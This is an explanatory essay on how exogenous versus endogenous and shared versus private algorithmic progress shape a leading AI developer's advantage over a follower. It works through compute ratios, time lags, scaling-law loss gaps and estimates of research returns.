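# Endogenous and Exogenous Algorithmic Progress in Models of AI Leads

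## What an AI lead is and how algorithmic progress enters it

Algorithmic progress in artificial intelligence is the discovery of methods that let a developer reach the same capability with less computation. Better methods can make up for a shortage of chips, but a developer with more chips may also find better methods sooner. Anyone who models a race between AI developers or countries therefore has to make assumptions about where better methods come from and who gets to use them.

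Forecasts that start from the same number of chips and the same speed of progress today can predict opposite outcomes for a follower, depending on whether they treat algorithmic progress as exogenous or endogenous. Suppose that one developer has three times the compute of another. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) assumes that better methods arrive at a steady pace and reach everybody, so the follower ends up close to the leader in performance, even if its budget never grows and the leader's grows more than threefold a year. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the opposite expectation, which is more a belief about strategy than a worked-out model. On this view, once AI systems do most of the research, the pace of progress depends on how good a developer's own systems are at research, so any gap can only grow and even a small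 early lead becomes insurmountable.

### Compute, efficiency and effective compute

Training compute (C) is the computation used to train a model. Developers usually count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), the elementary arithmetic steps that a chip performs. Research compute (R) is the computation a developer uses to find better methods, by running experiments and AI systems that do research. Research compute can exceed training compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that final training runs took 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and experiments the other 90%.

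Algorithmic efficiency (A) is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given capability, so doubling A halves the compute needed. Many writers call a rise in A "software progress", and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* likewise explains that term as a fall in the training compute a developer needs. Cunningham and colleagues use the example of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. The training time needed to match its accuracy at predicting text fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. By that measure, A rose 700-fold, or about 2.5-fold a year.

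Effective compute is the product A times C. Tom Davidson's compute-centric framework, published by Open Philanthropy, gives the example that one FLOP with 2025 software may be worth ten FLOP with 2020 software.

Now let the leader train a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP and the follower with 10^26. While they use the same methods, their effective compute stands at 3 to 1. The leader then finds a method that doubles its efficiency and keeps it secret, and the ratio becomes 6 to 1. If the follower learns the method, the ratio drops back to 3 to 1, and there it stays, however many further methods the two share. The reason is that the ratio of effective compute is itself a product:

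(leader's A ÷ follower's A) × (leader's C ÷ follower's C)

Sharing can bring the efficiency factor down to 1. It leaves the compute factor alone.

Treating A as one number that multiplies everyone's compute equally is a simplification. Some methods help large models more than small ones, so a leader who trains larger models gains more from these methods, even when everyone knows them.

### Three ways to measure a lead

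One measure of a lead is the ratio between the leader's and the follower's effective compute. Another is the gap in performance, such as the difference between two models' test scores. Newspapers and governments tend to prefer the lag, which is the time the follower needs to reach the leader's present level. For example, TIME, citing Epoch AI, reports that Chinese language models have trailed American ones by seven months on average.

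Converting a ratio of effective compute into a lag requires a growth rate. If the follower's effective compute multiplies by g each year, it reaches the leader's current level in ln(ratio) ÷ ln(g) years. At 12-fold annual growth, a tenfold ratio is a lag of 2.30 ÷ 2.48 = 0.93 years, or about 11 months. (*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) puts recent growth at roughly tenfold a year, which would make the lag 12 months.) If growth slows to fourfold a year, the lag rises to 20 months even though the ratio is unchanged. If the ratio doubles to 20 while growth speeds up to 100-fold a year, the lag shrinks to about eight months.

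*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026), a working paper on what a pause in AI development would require, distinguishes two measures of a follower's lag. The calendar lag is how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level, and the catch-up time is how long the leader could halt before the follower caught up. The two are equal when both developers' effective compute grows at the same constant rate. In Gan's scenario, the follower has a calendar lag of six months but would need 12 months to catch a halted leader, because much of its progress comes from knowledge that passes from the leader, and this flow shrinks as the gap closes. If both developers pause for two years, the capability gap does not change, but the catch-up time falls to 5.74 months because the stock of compute keeps growing during the pause. These figures come from an illustrative calibration and are not estimates for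 real countries, but the mechanism does not depend on their exact values.

The performance gap between a leader and a follower can shrink even as the ratio of their effective compute and the follower's lag in time both grow. Gundlach and colleagues measure performance by loss, the error a model makes in predicting text, which falls towards a floor as effective compute rises. In their model, hardware improves 1.4-fold a year and algorithms 2.8-fold for both developers. The leader also multiplies its spending by about 3.57 each year, while the follower's stays constant. The loss gap peaks a little over three years after the two start level, when the leader has about 70 times the follower's effective compute. By the tenth year, the loss gap has shrunk to less than half its peak, although the compute ratio has reached roughly 340,000 and the lag exceeds nine years.

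Whether the gap between leader and follower closes then depends largely on the performance measure. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same research group, proves that in this kind of model the gap eventually closes on any score with an upper limit, but persists or grows on many scores without one. The two kinds of score can describe the same skill. For example, if a task consists of many independent steps, and the leader fails at 0.1% of steps and the follower at 1%, their success rates on single steps differ by 0.9 percentage points. But the longest task that each completes at least half the time is about 690 steps for the leader and 69 for the follower. If both then cut their error rates tenfold, the difference on single steps falls to 0.09 percentage points, while the difference in task length grows from about 620 steps to about 6,200.

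Both numbers are valid. Fogelson and colleagues compare two software engineers who use coding agents. One checks the agent's work every few hours, so she cares about its success rate within that interval and will eventually hardly notice which model she is using. The other wants to hand over the longest task possible, so he will continue to notice differences between models.

Discussions of the United States and China mix the measures. Anthropic, in a piece of policy advocacy, credits democracies with a substantial lead in compute but describes Chinese laboratories as "not far behind" on model intelligence. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* gives the United States five times China's advanced chips, but its scenario has China only three to six months behind through 2028. The gap is small partly because the forecasters expect China to pool its chips, so that its main project would hold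 10% of the world's AI compute against 15–20% for the leading American one. The American project would then have only 1.5 to 2 times as much compute as the Chinese one, even though the national ratio is five. With equally efficient methods and 12-fold annual growth, a ratio of 1.5 to 2 corresponds to a lead of about two to three and a half months, while a fivefold ratio would correspond to nearly eight.

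### Exogenous and endogenous progress

Economists asked where better methods come from long before anyone asked this about AI. In Robert Solow's 1956 growth model, technology improves at a rate the model takes as given. Nobody in the model pays for the improvement or can speed it up, and every producer can use it. A country that saves more becomes richer, but its long-run growth rate stays the same. Such progress is called exogenous because it is set outside the model, usually as a function of time.

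Paul Romer's 1990 model made progress endogenous, meaning that the model derives it from research inputs. Firms pay for research because they expect to profit from the results. To explain how they can, Romer distinguished whether knowledge is rival from whether it is excludable. A good is rival if one person's use of it prevents another's. An hour on a chip is rival because two developers cannot both train on it, while a training method is nonrival because any number of developers can use it at once. A good is excludable if its owner can keep others from using it, which depends on law, secrecy and industry custom.

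A trained model's weights, the numbers that training produces, are nonrival because a developer can run any number of copies after paying for training once. They are also excludable, as long as the developer keeps them on its own servers. Training methods are harder to keep from rivals. AI Futures Project points out that rivals can learn a lot from published papers, a model's documentation, talking to the model, and the researchers they hire away.

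In Romer's model, an inventor has the sole right to sell goods based on a new design, but every other researcher may study the design and build on it. Inventors produce knowledge deliberately and for profit, yet much of it is still common property, so endogenous progress need not be private.

In 1995, Charles Jones objected to another implication of Romer's equations, that more researchers would mean permanently faster growth. The number of researchers in rich countries had risen several times over without growth speeding up. In Jones's model, new ideas become harder to find as old ones accumulate, so steady progress takes ever more research effort. Most economic models of algorithmic progress derive from this one. Cunningham and colleagues start with it and replace the economy's technology with algorithmic efficiency.

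### Arrives or produced, shared or private

Writers on AI competition often conflate two questions when they use the contrast between "exogenous" and "endogenous" progress to determine whether a leader pulls away. One is whether progress arrives by itself or research produces it. The other is whether every developer can use it or only the one that found it. Any answer to one is compatible with any answer to the other.

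The model of Gundlach and colleagues is the clearest example of exogenous, shared algorithmic progress. In it, efficiency rises 2.8-fold a year for everyone, regardless of what anyone does.

*GATE* (2025), the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model from the research institute Epoch AI, combines produced progress with sharing. An imaginary planner decides how much of the economy's output to spend on chips, hardware research and software research. Spending on software research raises software efficiency, the model's equivalent of A, though the gains slow as efficiency nears a ceiling. Better software makes every installed chip more useful, while better hardware benefits only new chips. The extra effective compute allows larger training runs, and the resulting models automate a larger share of work, which raises output and gives the planner more to invest.

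Progress in *GATE* is fully endogenous, but the model has no leader or follower. Epoch AI chose a planner to avoid arbitrary assumptions about how AI markets work, so software efficiency belongs to the economy as a whole. An optional extension makes the planner undervalue research, to imitate investors who do not capture all the benefits of their discoveries, but it does not specify which competitor receives the rest.

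AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which forecasts how fast AI could automate its own development, is the nearest example of a model in which progress is produced and private. It follows a single project, whose progress depends on its own compute for experiments, how much of its coding AI has taken over, and its "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. Two such projects with no knowledge passing between them would make a fully private race.

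Private progress is exogenous when a developer grows more efficient for no reason the model gives and keeps the gain to itself. A forecaster makes this assumption, odd as it sounds, by copying a developer-specific multiplier from a statistical estimate without modelling the research behind it. Mertens and colleagues (2026), for example, estimate in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* that technology specific to single developers made differences of up to 61-fold in the compute needed for a given capability, while shared improvements raised compute efficiency 7.5-fold over their sample period.

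| | Shared: every developer can use the gain | Private: only the discoverer can use it |
|---|---|---|
| **Arrives: the model takes it as given** | Gundlach and colleagues: A rises 2.8-fold a year for everyone | A given multiplier for each developer, of the kind Mertens and colleagues estimate |
| **Produced: the model derives it from research** | *GATE*: economy-wide research spending raises one common A | AI Futures Project: a project's own experiments and AI researchers raise its A |

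The grid's rows represent a modelling choice, and its columns mark the two ends of a scale. Fogelson and colleagues let all efficiency gains reach every developer, but they call this a simplification because a frontier company may well keep some of its discoveries to itself. Gan's follower falls between the two ends because it does its own research and also absorbs the leader's knowledge. In the calibration, this absorbed knowledge accounts for 81% of the follower's progress at the start.

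## Progress that arrives freely and reaches every developer

The simplest assumption a forecaster can make about algorithmic progress is that better training methods appear at a steady pace, require no investment, and become available to every developer on the same day. The consequences for a leader and a follower take only a few lines to derive.

### The compute gap remains and the lag shortens

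Let A be the algorithmic efficiency that all developers have at a given time. The leader's effective compute is A × C(leader) and the follower's is A × C(follower). In the ratio of the two, A cancels:

(A × C(leader)) ÷ (A × C(follower)) = C(leader) ÷ C(follower) = k

The ratio of effective compute therefore always equals the compute ratio k, regardless of the pace of algorithmic progress. k stays constant if both developers expand their training compute at the same rate, and rises if the leader expands faster.

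Free progress does affect the lag, which for a ratio of k comes to

lag = ln k ÷ ln g

Here g is the yearly growth factor of efficiency multiplied by that of training compute. Faster algorithmic progress raises g and shortens the lag, but the lag reaches zero only if k is 1.

This original calculation uses round numbers and is not an estimate for any real pair of developers. The leader has 3 times the follower's compute, efficiency grows 3-fold a year for everyone, and each developer's training compute grows 4-fold a year. Effective compute therefore grows 12-fold a year, and the follower's lag is ln 3 ÷ ln 12 ≈ 0.44 years, or about 5.3 months. After five years, both developers have roughly 250,000 times as much effective compute, but the leader still has 3 times as much as the follower and the lag is still 5.3 months.

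Without any algorithmic progress, the same follower would be 9.5 months behind. A leader whose methods were also twice as efficient would be 8.7 months ahead, until those methods became freely available.

The assumed growth rates are close to measured ones. Fogelson and colleagues use 2.8-fold a year for algorithms and about 4.1-fold for frontier training compute. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020, a rate that would shorten the lag in the example to 4.9 months.

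If the leader halts, the follower catches up after the same 5.3 months, because new methods keep arriving whether or not the leader is working. This is a strong assumption, and it does not hold in Gan's scenario, where part of the follower's progress depends on the leader staying ahead.

A also cancels only if progress multiplies everyone's resources by the same factor. *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe, 2020) considers several ways in which AI systems might learn more from the same data. In one, better methods have the effect of multiplying every developer's data by a constant, which leaves the ratios between developers unchanged. In another, they have the effect of adding the same amount of data for every developer, as might happen when simulations or related tasks supply training examples. If one developer has 3 units and another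 has 1, and each receives 10 more, the ratio falls from 3 to 1.18. Free sharing can therefore narrow the relative gap in resources if developers share the resources themselves, but not if they only share ways to use them better. Methods that help larger models more would instead push the ratio of effective compute above k.

### Wider access and a moving frontier

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, used the shared-progress assumption to ask whether falling costs erode the position of the biggest spenders. Their model has two steps. Hardware turns an investment in dollars into a number of operations, and algorithms turn those operations into performance:

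performance = f_a(f_h(investment))

Both functions improve over time for everyone. Pilz and colleagues, adapting Tucker and colleagues' work on data, distinguish two effects of this improvement. The access effect is that a given level of performance requires less investment. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test collection, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a given investment buys higher performance, which benefits large investors too.

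Pilz and colleagues illustrate the effects with a large investor, a medium-sized company and an individual, who reach "Capability X" in turn. Their curves are conceptual and have no numbers, so the figures here are only an example. If the three spend $10 million, $1 million and $100,000 on training, and hardware and algorithms together improve 3.9-fold a year, the company reaches Capability X 1.7 years after the large investor, and the individual 3.4 years after. By the time the individual reaches it, the large investor has 100 times the effective compute that Capability X requires.

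Access to any particular capability therefore spreads while the distance to the frontier, measured in effective compute, stays the same. As a result, Heim and Pilz argue in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, the large investor may already have a more dangerous capability by the time a smaller developer reaches a dangerous one. They call the time between a capability's first discovery and its spread a "critical period", in which governments can prepare defences. This period is a time lag, so faster free progress shortens it.

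Shared progress also never changes who is ahead. Tucker and colleagues conclude that it has no effect in a pure winner-take-all market, where customers only care which product is best. In other markets it can help the leader. A self-driving car has little commercial value until it is safe enough to sell, so a shared improvement that makes only the leader's car safe enough gives the leader a temporary monopoly. A method that raises user engagement by 5% earns more for a company with a billion users than for one with a million.

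The model of Pilz and colleagues makes the simplifying assumptions that investments stay constant, that everyone has equal access to improvements, and that developers have only the models they train themselves. In practice, large investors have raised their spending faster than others and keep some of their methods secret, which both widen the gap. But some leaders publish their models' weights, which gives everyone the result of a large training run without paying for it. Publishing weights is closer to Tucker and colleagues' case of handing out extra data than to sharing a method, and it can remove a compute gap at least until the leader trains its next model.

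Pilz and colleagues note that a ceiling on performance also lets followers catch up. Programs that read handwritten digits have been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so a developer with a thousand times the compute has almost nothing left to gain. When there is a ceiling, the leader reaches it first and the others reach it later. Pilz and colleagues treat the ceiling as a complication of their main result, but in the model of Gundlach and colleagues it determines the outcome.

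### A fixed budget against a growing one

Gundlach and colleagues make the same assumption about algorithms, but only their leader's budget grows, so k rises without limit. They calculate both developers' losses with a scaling law, an equation fitted to past training runs that predicts a model's loss from its effective compute E:

loss = 1.7 + 1070 × E^(−0.155)

The 1.7 is the floor, and it cancels when one subtracts the leader's loss from the follower's, leaving

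loss gap = 1070 × [(g_h × g_a)^t × C₀]^(−0.155) − 1070 × [(g_h × g_a × g_i)^t × C₀]^(−0.155)

Here t is the number of years since both started with the same compute C₀. The yearly growth factors are g_h = 1.4 for hardware, g_a = 2.8 for algorithms and g_i = 3.57 for the leader's investment. The starting budget is $1,000, which buys about 10^20 FLOP. Putting these values into the formula gives:

| Years since equal start | Leader's compute ÷ follower's | Follower's loss | Leader's loss | Gap |
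|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2.550 | 2.550 | 0 |
| 1 | 3.6 | 2.388 | 2.265 | 0.123 |
| 3 | 45 | 2.150 | 1.949 | 0.201 |
| 5 | 580 | 1.995 | 1.810 | 0.185 |
| 10 | 340,000 | 1.802 | 1.714 | 0.088 |
| 20 | 110 billion | 1.712 | 1.700 | 0.012 |

At first the gap widens because the leader's loss falls faster. After five years, the leader has only 0.11 of removable loss left, while the follower has 0.29. The gap shrinks from then on because the follower's loss has further to fall, even though the leader's compute advantage keeps multiplying.

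Setting the derivative of the gap to zero gives the time of the peak:

t(peak) = ln[ln(g_h × g_a × g_i) ÷ ln(g_h × g_a)] ÷ (0.155 × ln g_i) = 3.3 years

The starting compute C₀ does not appear in this expression, so the leader's advantage over a developer with any fixed budget peaks 3.3 years after that budget was last enough for a state-of-the-art model. But the timing depends heavily on the exponent: with 0.057, from an older scaling law, instead of 0.155, the peak comes after nine or ten years.

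Gundlach and colleagues offer weak evidence for convergence. They compared the best models overall with the best ones in a fixed price range on a knowledge test, and the gap in scores narrowed quickly. But this comparison reflects the cost of running a good model, not the cost of training one. For training, they had to use model size as a rough proxy for compute, and by that measure the gap looked constant or growing, though they call these data inconclusive. They are also unsure whether their model applies to systems that learn by trial and error or from data they generate themselves, since the scaling law describes how well a model imitates a fixed body of human text.

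### Why the choice of measure decides the result

In the worked example, the follower catches up only when the lead is measured in loss. Suppose the leader trains with 3 × 10^26 FLOP and the follower with 10^26, and the effective compute of both grows 12-fold a year. Under the same scaling law, the loss gap falls from 0.016 to 0.002 within five years, only because both losses approach the same floor. Over those years, the ratio of their effective compute stays at 3 and the follower's lag stays at 5.3 months.

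On other scales, the same two developers' scores do not converge. If a score rises in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute, a constant ratio of effective compute produces a constant gap in scores. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score without a fixed maximum, roughly follows this pattern. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, a 5.3-month lag produces a constant gap of about six points. If a score is instead proportional to some power of effective compute, as the length of task a model can complete seems to be, the absolute gap grows every year.

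Fogelson and colleagues consider the case in which, as in the 2025 paper, the leader's effective compute grows at a faster exponential rate than the follower's. They call a measure "meek" if the gap eventually vanishes and "mighty" if it does not. Their proof that every measure with an upper limit is meek is short: provided that more compute never lowers the score, both developers' scores rise towards the same limit, so the difference between them goes to zero. For a measure without an upper limit, the gap vanishes only if the score P grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute:

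P(C) ÷ log log C → 0 as C grows

(The theorem also requires that the score's growth relative to log log C eventually moves in only one direction.)

The double logarithm comes from the difference between the two growth rates. In the 2025 paper, the follower's effective compute grows 3.92-fold a year and the leader's 14-fold. Since 14 is about 3.92 to the power of 1.93, the leader's growth since the start is always close to the square of the follower's. When the follower has 1,000 times its original effective compute, the leader has roughly 600,000 times. Squaring a number doubles its logarithm, which adds a constant 0.69 to log log C. The gap on a score that follows log log C therefore settles at a constant, and it vanishes only on a score that grows even more slowly. This condition is very demanding because log log C already grows slowly, rising only from 4.1 to 4.8 as C goes from 10^26 to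 10^52 FLOP. For a constant ratio, such as the 3 in the worked example, the condition is looser, and the gap vanishes on any similarly well-behaved score that grows more slowly than log C.

Fogelson and colleagues also illustrate the difference with data from METR, an organisation that measures AI systems by their time horizon. This is the length of task, in human working time, that a system completes with a 50% success rate. They assume that the frontier's time horizon doubles every seven months and that a developer with a fixed budget follows the same trend at 55% of the speed. With their constants, four years after the equal start, the frontier model completes 71% of four-hour tasks and the fixed-budget model completes 28%. Six years later, the frontier model completes 99.9% and the fixed-budget model 92%, so the gap has fallen from 43 percentage points to 8. Over the same six years, the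 gap between their time horizons grows from about 10 hours to about 14,000 hours. They present these curves as stylised estimates rather than forecasts, but both follow from the same assumptions about compute and sharing.

Competition can keep a leader's advantage valuable even on a meek measure. If a contract goes to whichever model scores highest, the leader wins it whether the margin is 0.002 or 0.2. When chance affects the result, however, a tiny margin may give the leader little more than even odds of winning. Fogelson and colleagues exclude such contests from their framework because the reward depends on both developers' performance.

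### How much sharing convergence requires

Fogelson and colleagues admit that secret methods, such as the developer-specific technology in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, could substantially slow a follower's progress and so weaken the catch-up mechanism. But they maintain that their framework holds in the long run as long as the rate of shared algorithmic progress stays above zero.

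If algorithmic progress arrives freely and reaches every developer, a follower's score converges with the leader's on any measure that has an upper limit. A follower whose effective compute grows by any constant percentage a year will eventually pass every level of compute, so its score approaches the limit. This holds however fast the leader moves, because the leader cannot exceed the limit either. Free algorithmic progress is not even necessary, since cheaper hardware increases the compute a fixed budget can buy, and the follower would converge without receiving any new algorithms.

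But the loss gap may take a very long time to shrink. In the 2025 paper's example, it falls to 0.1, about half its peak, after 9.3 years. The table below shows how long this takes if the follower receives less of the free progress while the leader's effective compute still grows 14-fold a year.

| Yearly improvement that reaches the follower | Years until the loss gap falls to 0.1 |
|---|---|
| Algorithms 180%, hardware 40% (the original case) | 9.3 |
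| Algorithms 10%, hardware 40% | 32 |
| Algorithms 0%, hardware 40% | 41 |
| Algorithms 1%, hardware 0% | about 1,400 |

With algorithms at 10%, the gap also peaks higher before it shrinks, at 0.50 instead of 0.20. A company or government that cares about the next decade would see a leader pulling away, even though the gap eventually closes, as the theorem predicts.

The claim also fails if the rate of sharing stays positive but fades. Suppose that shared methods raise efficiency 2.8-fold in the first year, and that the logarithm of each year's gain is half that of the year before, so that the next gains are 1.67-fold and 1.29-fold. The follower's total gain then never exceeds 2.8² = 7.84-fold. If hardware and the follower's budget also stay constant, its loss can never fall below about 2.32, while the leader's continues to fall towards 1.7 and the gap widens towards 0.62. The follower converges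 with the leader on a bounded measure only if its total improvement grows without limit, and a positive rate every year does not guarantee that.

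## Progress produced by each developer's own research compute

Suppose instead that each developer has to find all its methods with its own research compute and keeps what it finds to itself. A leader with more chips can then both train larger models and run more experiments. How much the extra experiments help depends on how quickly research runs into diminishing returns.

### A research equation for each developer

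The usual way to describe this is the equation from Jones's growth model, with a separate copy for each developer:

growth rate of A = θ × R^λ × A^(−β)

A is the developer's algorithmic efficiency and R is its research compute. The constant θ (theta) represents how productive its research is, including the skill of its researchers.

λ (lambda) describes the effect of extra effort at a given moment. With λ = 0.4, a developer that doubles its research compute overnight speeds up its progress by a factor of 2^0.4, or 1.32. The gain falls short of double if teams duplicate each other's work, or if they have to wait for one experiment before they can design the next.

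β (beta) describes how much harder new methods become to find as old ones accumulate. With β = 0.5, a developer whose methods are already twice as efficient progresses at only 71% of the speed with the same research compute.

The return to research, r = λ/β, is the percentage by which long-run efficiency rises for each 1% increase in research input. With the exponents above, r is 0.8, so a developer needs about 2.4 times the research compute to double its efficiency in the long run. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) explains that r matters more than either exponent alone because, if research input grows at a steady rate, efficiency eventually grows at r times that rate.

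They also note that the equation contains older growth models as special cases. If λ and β are both zero, efficiency grows at the rate θ no matter how much research anyone does, which is the assumption behind free progress. Romer's model has λ = 1 and β = 0.

### Two developers who copy nothing

The following results for a leader and a follower are an original derivation from Jones's equation. Both developers have the same θ, λ and β, and neither learns anything from the other. Their research compute grows at the same rate g, and the leader always has k times as much as the follower.

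Rearranging the equation shows that A^β rises by β × θ × R^λ per year. Apart from its starting value, A^β is therefore a running total of past research. When research compute grows exponentially, recent research dominates this total, which settles at a fixed multiple of the current R^λ:

A^β → θ ÷ (r × g) × R^λ

Raising both sides to the power 1/β turns R^λ into R^r. The remaining constant is the same for both developers and cancels in the ratio:

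leader's A ÷ follower's A → k^r

The leader also trains with k times the compute, so

ratio of effective compute → k × k^r = k^(1 + r)

In the worked example, k is 3 and r is 0.8, so the leader's methods end up 3^0.8 = 2.4 times as efficient as the follower's. The leader's effective compute is 3^1.8 = 7.2 times as large as the follower's, compared with 3 times under free sharing.

It takes some years to get there. Suppose that the two developers share everything until one day they stop, and that their compute continues to grow fourfold a year. If the leader's efficiency is already on its long-run path, the gap opens as follows:

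| Years since sharing stopped | Leader's efficiency ÷ follower's | Leader's effective compute ÷ follower's |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 4.2 |
| 2 | 1.7 | 5.2 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 5.9 |
| 5 | 2.3 | 6.8 |
| 10 | 2.4 | 7.2 |

The gap stops growing because the leader has already used up more of the easy ideas. The leader has three times the other developer's research compute, which multiplies its rate of progress by 3^0.4 ≈ 1.55. Once its efficiency reaches 2.4 times the other developer's, the greater difficulty of finding new ideas divides that rate by 2.4^0.5, which is also about 1.55, and both developers improve at the same rate from then on.

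This balance requires β to be above zero. If methods never became harder to find, the leader's efficiency would grow 1.55 times as fast as the follower's forever. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that ideas get harder to find in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, and in software.

With β above zero, the gap keeps growing only if the compute ratio k grows, or if efficiency feeds back into research, as it does once AI systems act as researchers. When k grows, private research makes the ratio of effective compute grow faster than k. For example, if the leader's compute grows fivefold a year and the follower's fourfold, k rises by 25% a year, and the ratio of effective compute eventually rises by 49% a year.

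### The follower is the leader with a delay

Measured in time, the result is simpler. The follower has a third of the leader's compute, and compute grows fourfold a year, so the follower has as much compute today as the leader had

ln k ÷ g = ln 3 ÷ ln 4 = 0.79 years

ago, or about 9.5 months. This applies to its training compute and its research compute alike. Since its past research is the same as the leader's with a delay of 9.5 months, it has found as much as the leader had found 9.5 months ago.

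The value of r does not affect this delay. A higher r increases the ratio of effective compute, but it speeds up the growth of effective compute in the same proportion, so the two effects cancel. Any other rule that turns a developer's own history of compute into efficiency produces the same delay as Jones's equation, provided that the rule is the same for both developers and does not change over time.

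If the leader halted, the follower would need the same 9.5 months to catch up, because none of its progress comes from the leader. But real progress is less smooth. The efficiency of Stockfish, an open-source chess program that Erdil and colleagues studied, jumped in 2020 when its developers adopted neural networks. A follower that happened to make such a discovery early could lead for a while.

Someone who saw only how fast the frontier advanced could not tell whether developers shared their research or kept it private, and so could not infer the size of the lead. In the worked example with private research, efficiency grows 4^0.8 = 3.03-fold a year and effective compute grows 12.1-fold, almost the same as with free sharing. But the lag is 9.5 months instead of 5.3, and the ratio of effective compute is 7.2 instead of 3.

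Slower compute growth lengthens the follower's lag but doesn't change the long-run ratio of the two developers' effective compute. If both developers' compute grew only twofold a year, the ratio would still tend to 7.2, but the lag would double to 19 months. If their compute stopped growing, both would keep finding methods, but more and more slowly. The ratio would still tend to 7.2, and the follower would eventually need about 2.7 times as long as the leader to reach any given level of effective compute.

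### A model with compute as the only research input

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, used Jones's equation to ask how slower compute growth would affect AI capabilities. They model a single developer, OpenAI, with two equations:

time horizon = F(A × C)

yearly change in A ∝ A^(1 − β) × E^λ

E is experimental compute, and F is some function that turns effective compute into METR's time horizon. The second equation is the same as the one above, except that it gives the absolute change in A instead of its growth rate.

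The second equation leaves out both human and AI researchers. Whitfill and colleagues call this assumption contestable, but defend it because compute may be the main bottleneck and because leaving researchers out simplifies the relation between compute and time horizon. The assumption also implies that AI researchers cannot speed up progress without more compute, so Whitfill and colleagues present their forecasts as conditional on that.

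If training and experimental compute grow at the same rate, the model implies

growth rate of time horizon = γ × (1 + r) × growth rate of compute

where γ (gamma) is the percentage by which the time horizon rises for 1% more training compute. The factor 1 + r appears for the same reason as in k^(1 + r). More compute both enlarges training runs and improves methods. If the growth rate of compute halves, so does that of the time horizon.

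This strict proportionality requires γ to be constant. Whitfill and colleagues checked this on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but use the same training methods. After allowing each family and benchmark its own starting level, they found that a single slope explained 91% of the remaining variation in time horizons. Adjusting for models trained on more or less data than their size called for raised this to 95%. The estimated slope was 0.454, so doubling training compute lengthens the time horizon by 37%.

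Whitfill and colleagues do not consider this decisive, because it rests on two families and the relation seems to flatten among the largest models. The check also concerns only the first equation, so it provides little evidence about whether compute is what produces better methods. They acknowledge that other mathematical models would fit the same pattern.

The forecast combines OpenAI's compute from 2018 to 2025 with the company's own spending projections to 2030, in which growth slows from about 2028. In this scenario, AI systems reach a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. More demanding milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them falls in the years of slow growth. If the benefit of extra compute also weakens with scale, as the flattening suggests, the delay for a one-week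 horizon grows from two years to seven.

Their slope also converts the compute ratios in the worked example into ratios of time horizons. A leader with 7.2 times the follower's effective compute has a time horizon about 2.5 times as long. Under free sharing, the leader has three times the follower's effective compute and a time horizon about 1.6 times as long.

### Estimates of the return to research

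The simplest way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research input. Cunningham and colleagues do this for frontier AI developers. They get r = 1 by assuming that efficiency triples each year and that research input does too, since both staff and chips have grown roughly threefold a year.

This estimate depends on the growth rates used to calculate it. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of efficiency growth ranging from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year, depending on the scale of the models and on whether the estimates cover all stages of training. If research input triples each year, these estimates imply an r between 0.37 and 2.1. The method also assumes that efficiency has been growing at a constant rate.

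Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), apply the same method to OpenAI from late 2022 to 2025. Its compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff 2.3-fold. They give compute a weight of 0.67, because they guess that it accounts for about that share of research spending. With efficiency growing threefold a year, r comes to

1.1 ÷ (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.95

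The figures in this calculation are continuous growth rates, the natural logarithms of the yearly factors.

Better data are available for chess, where Stockfish's developers test every proposed change by having versions of the program play each other, and record how much each accepted change improves its rating. Erdil and colleagues converted these gains into the extra computing time that would have had the same effect, and used the number of tests as the research input. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* reports that they estimated r at about 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. This may be the closest published figure to a return to research compute, because the tests counted as research input are themselves computations.

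The estimates for four other kinds of software each rest on a single average growth rate for efficiency. Each was made by updating a broad range of possible values with that data point, using the number of authors who published in the field as the research input. All four central estimates exceed 1, but none rules out a value below 1. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) lists the central estimates and gives a range of 0.8 to 2.4 for computer vision.

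The last column below shows what each value of r would imply for a leader with 3 times the follower's compute, if the same r applied to research compute and nobody copied anything.

| Field | Research input | Estimated r | Implied ratio of effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | Tests | 0.83 | 7.5 |
| OpenAI, 2022–2025 | Compute and staff | 0.95 | 8.5 |
| Frontier AI developers | Chips and staff | 1 | 9 |
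| Linear programming (optimisation software) | Authors | 1.1 | 10 |
| Computer vision | Authors | 1.4 | 14 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | Authors | 1.6 | 17 |
| Solvers for logic puzzles | Authors | 3.5 | 140 |

For the US economy as a whole, Epoch AI puts r at only 0.25 to 0.32, which would imply a ratio of about 4. The high values for software are based on counts of people, so they do not show what a developer would gain from more chips. The choice of input can also determine whether an estimate exceeds 1. Ho and Whitfill's central estimate for language models is above 1 when they count published papers, but not when they use OpenAI's compute and staff.

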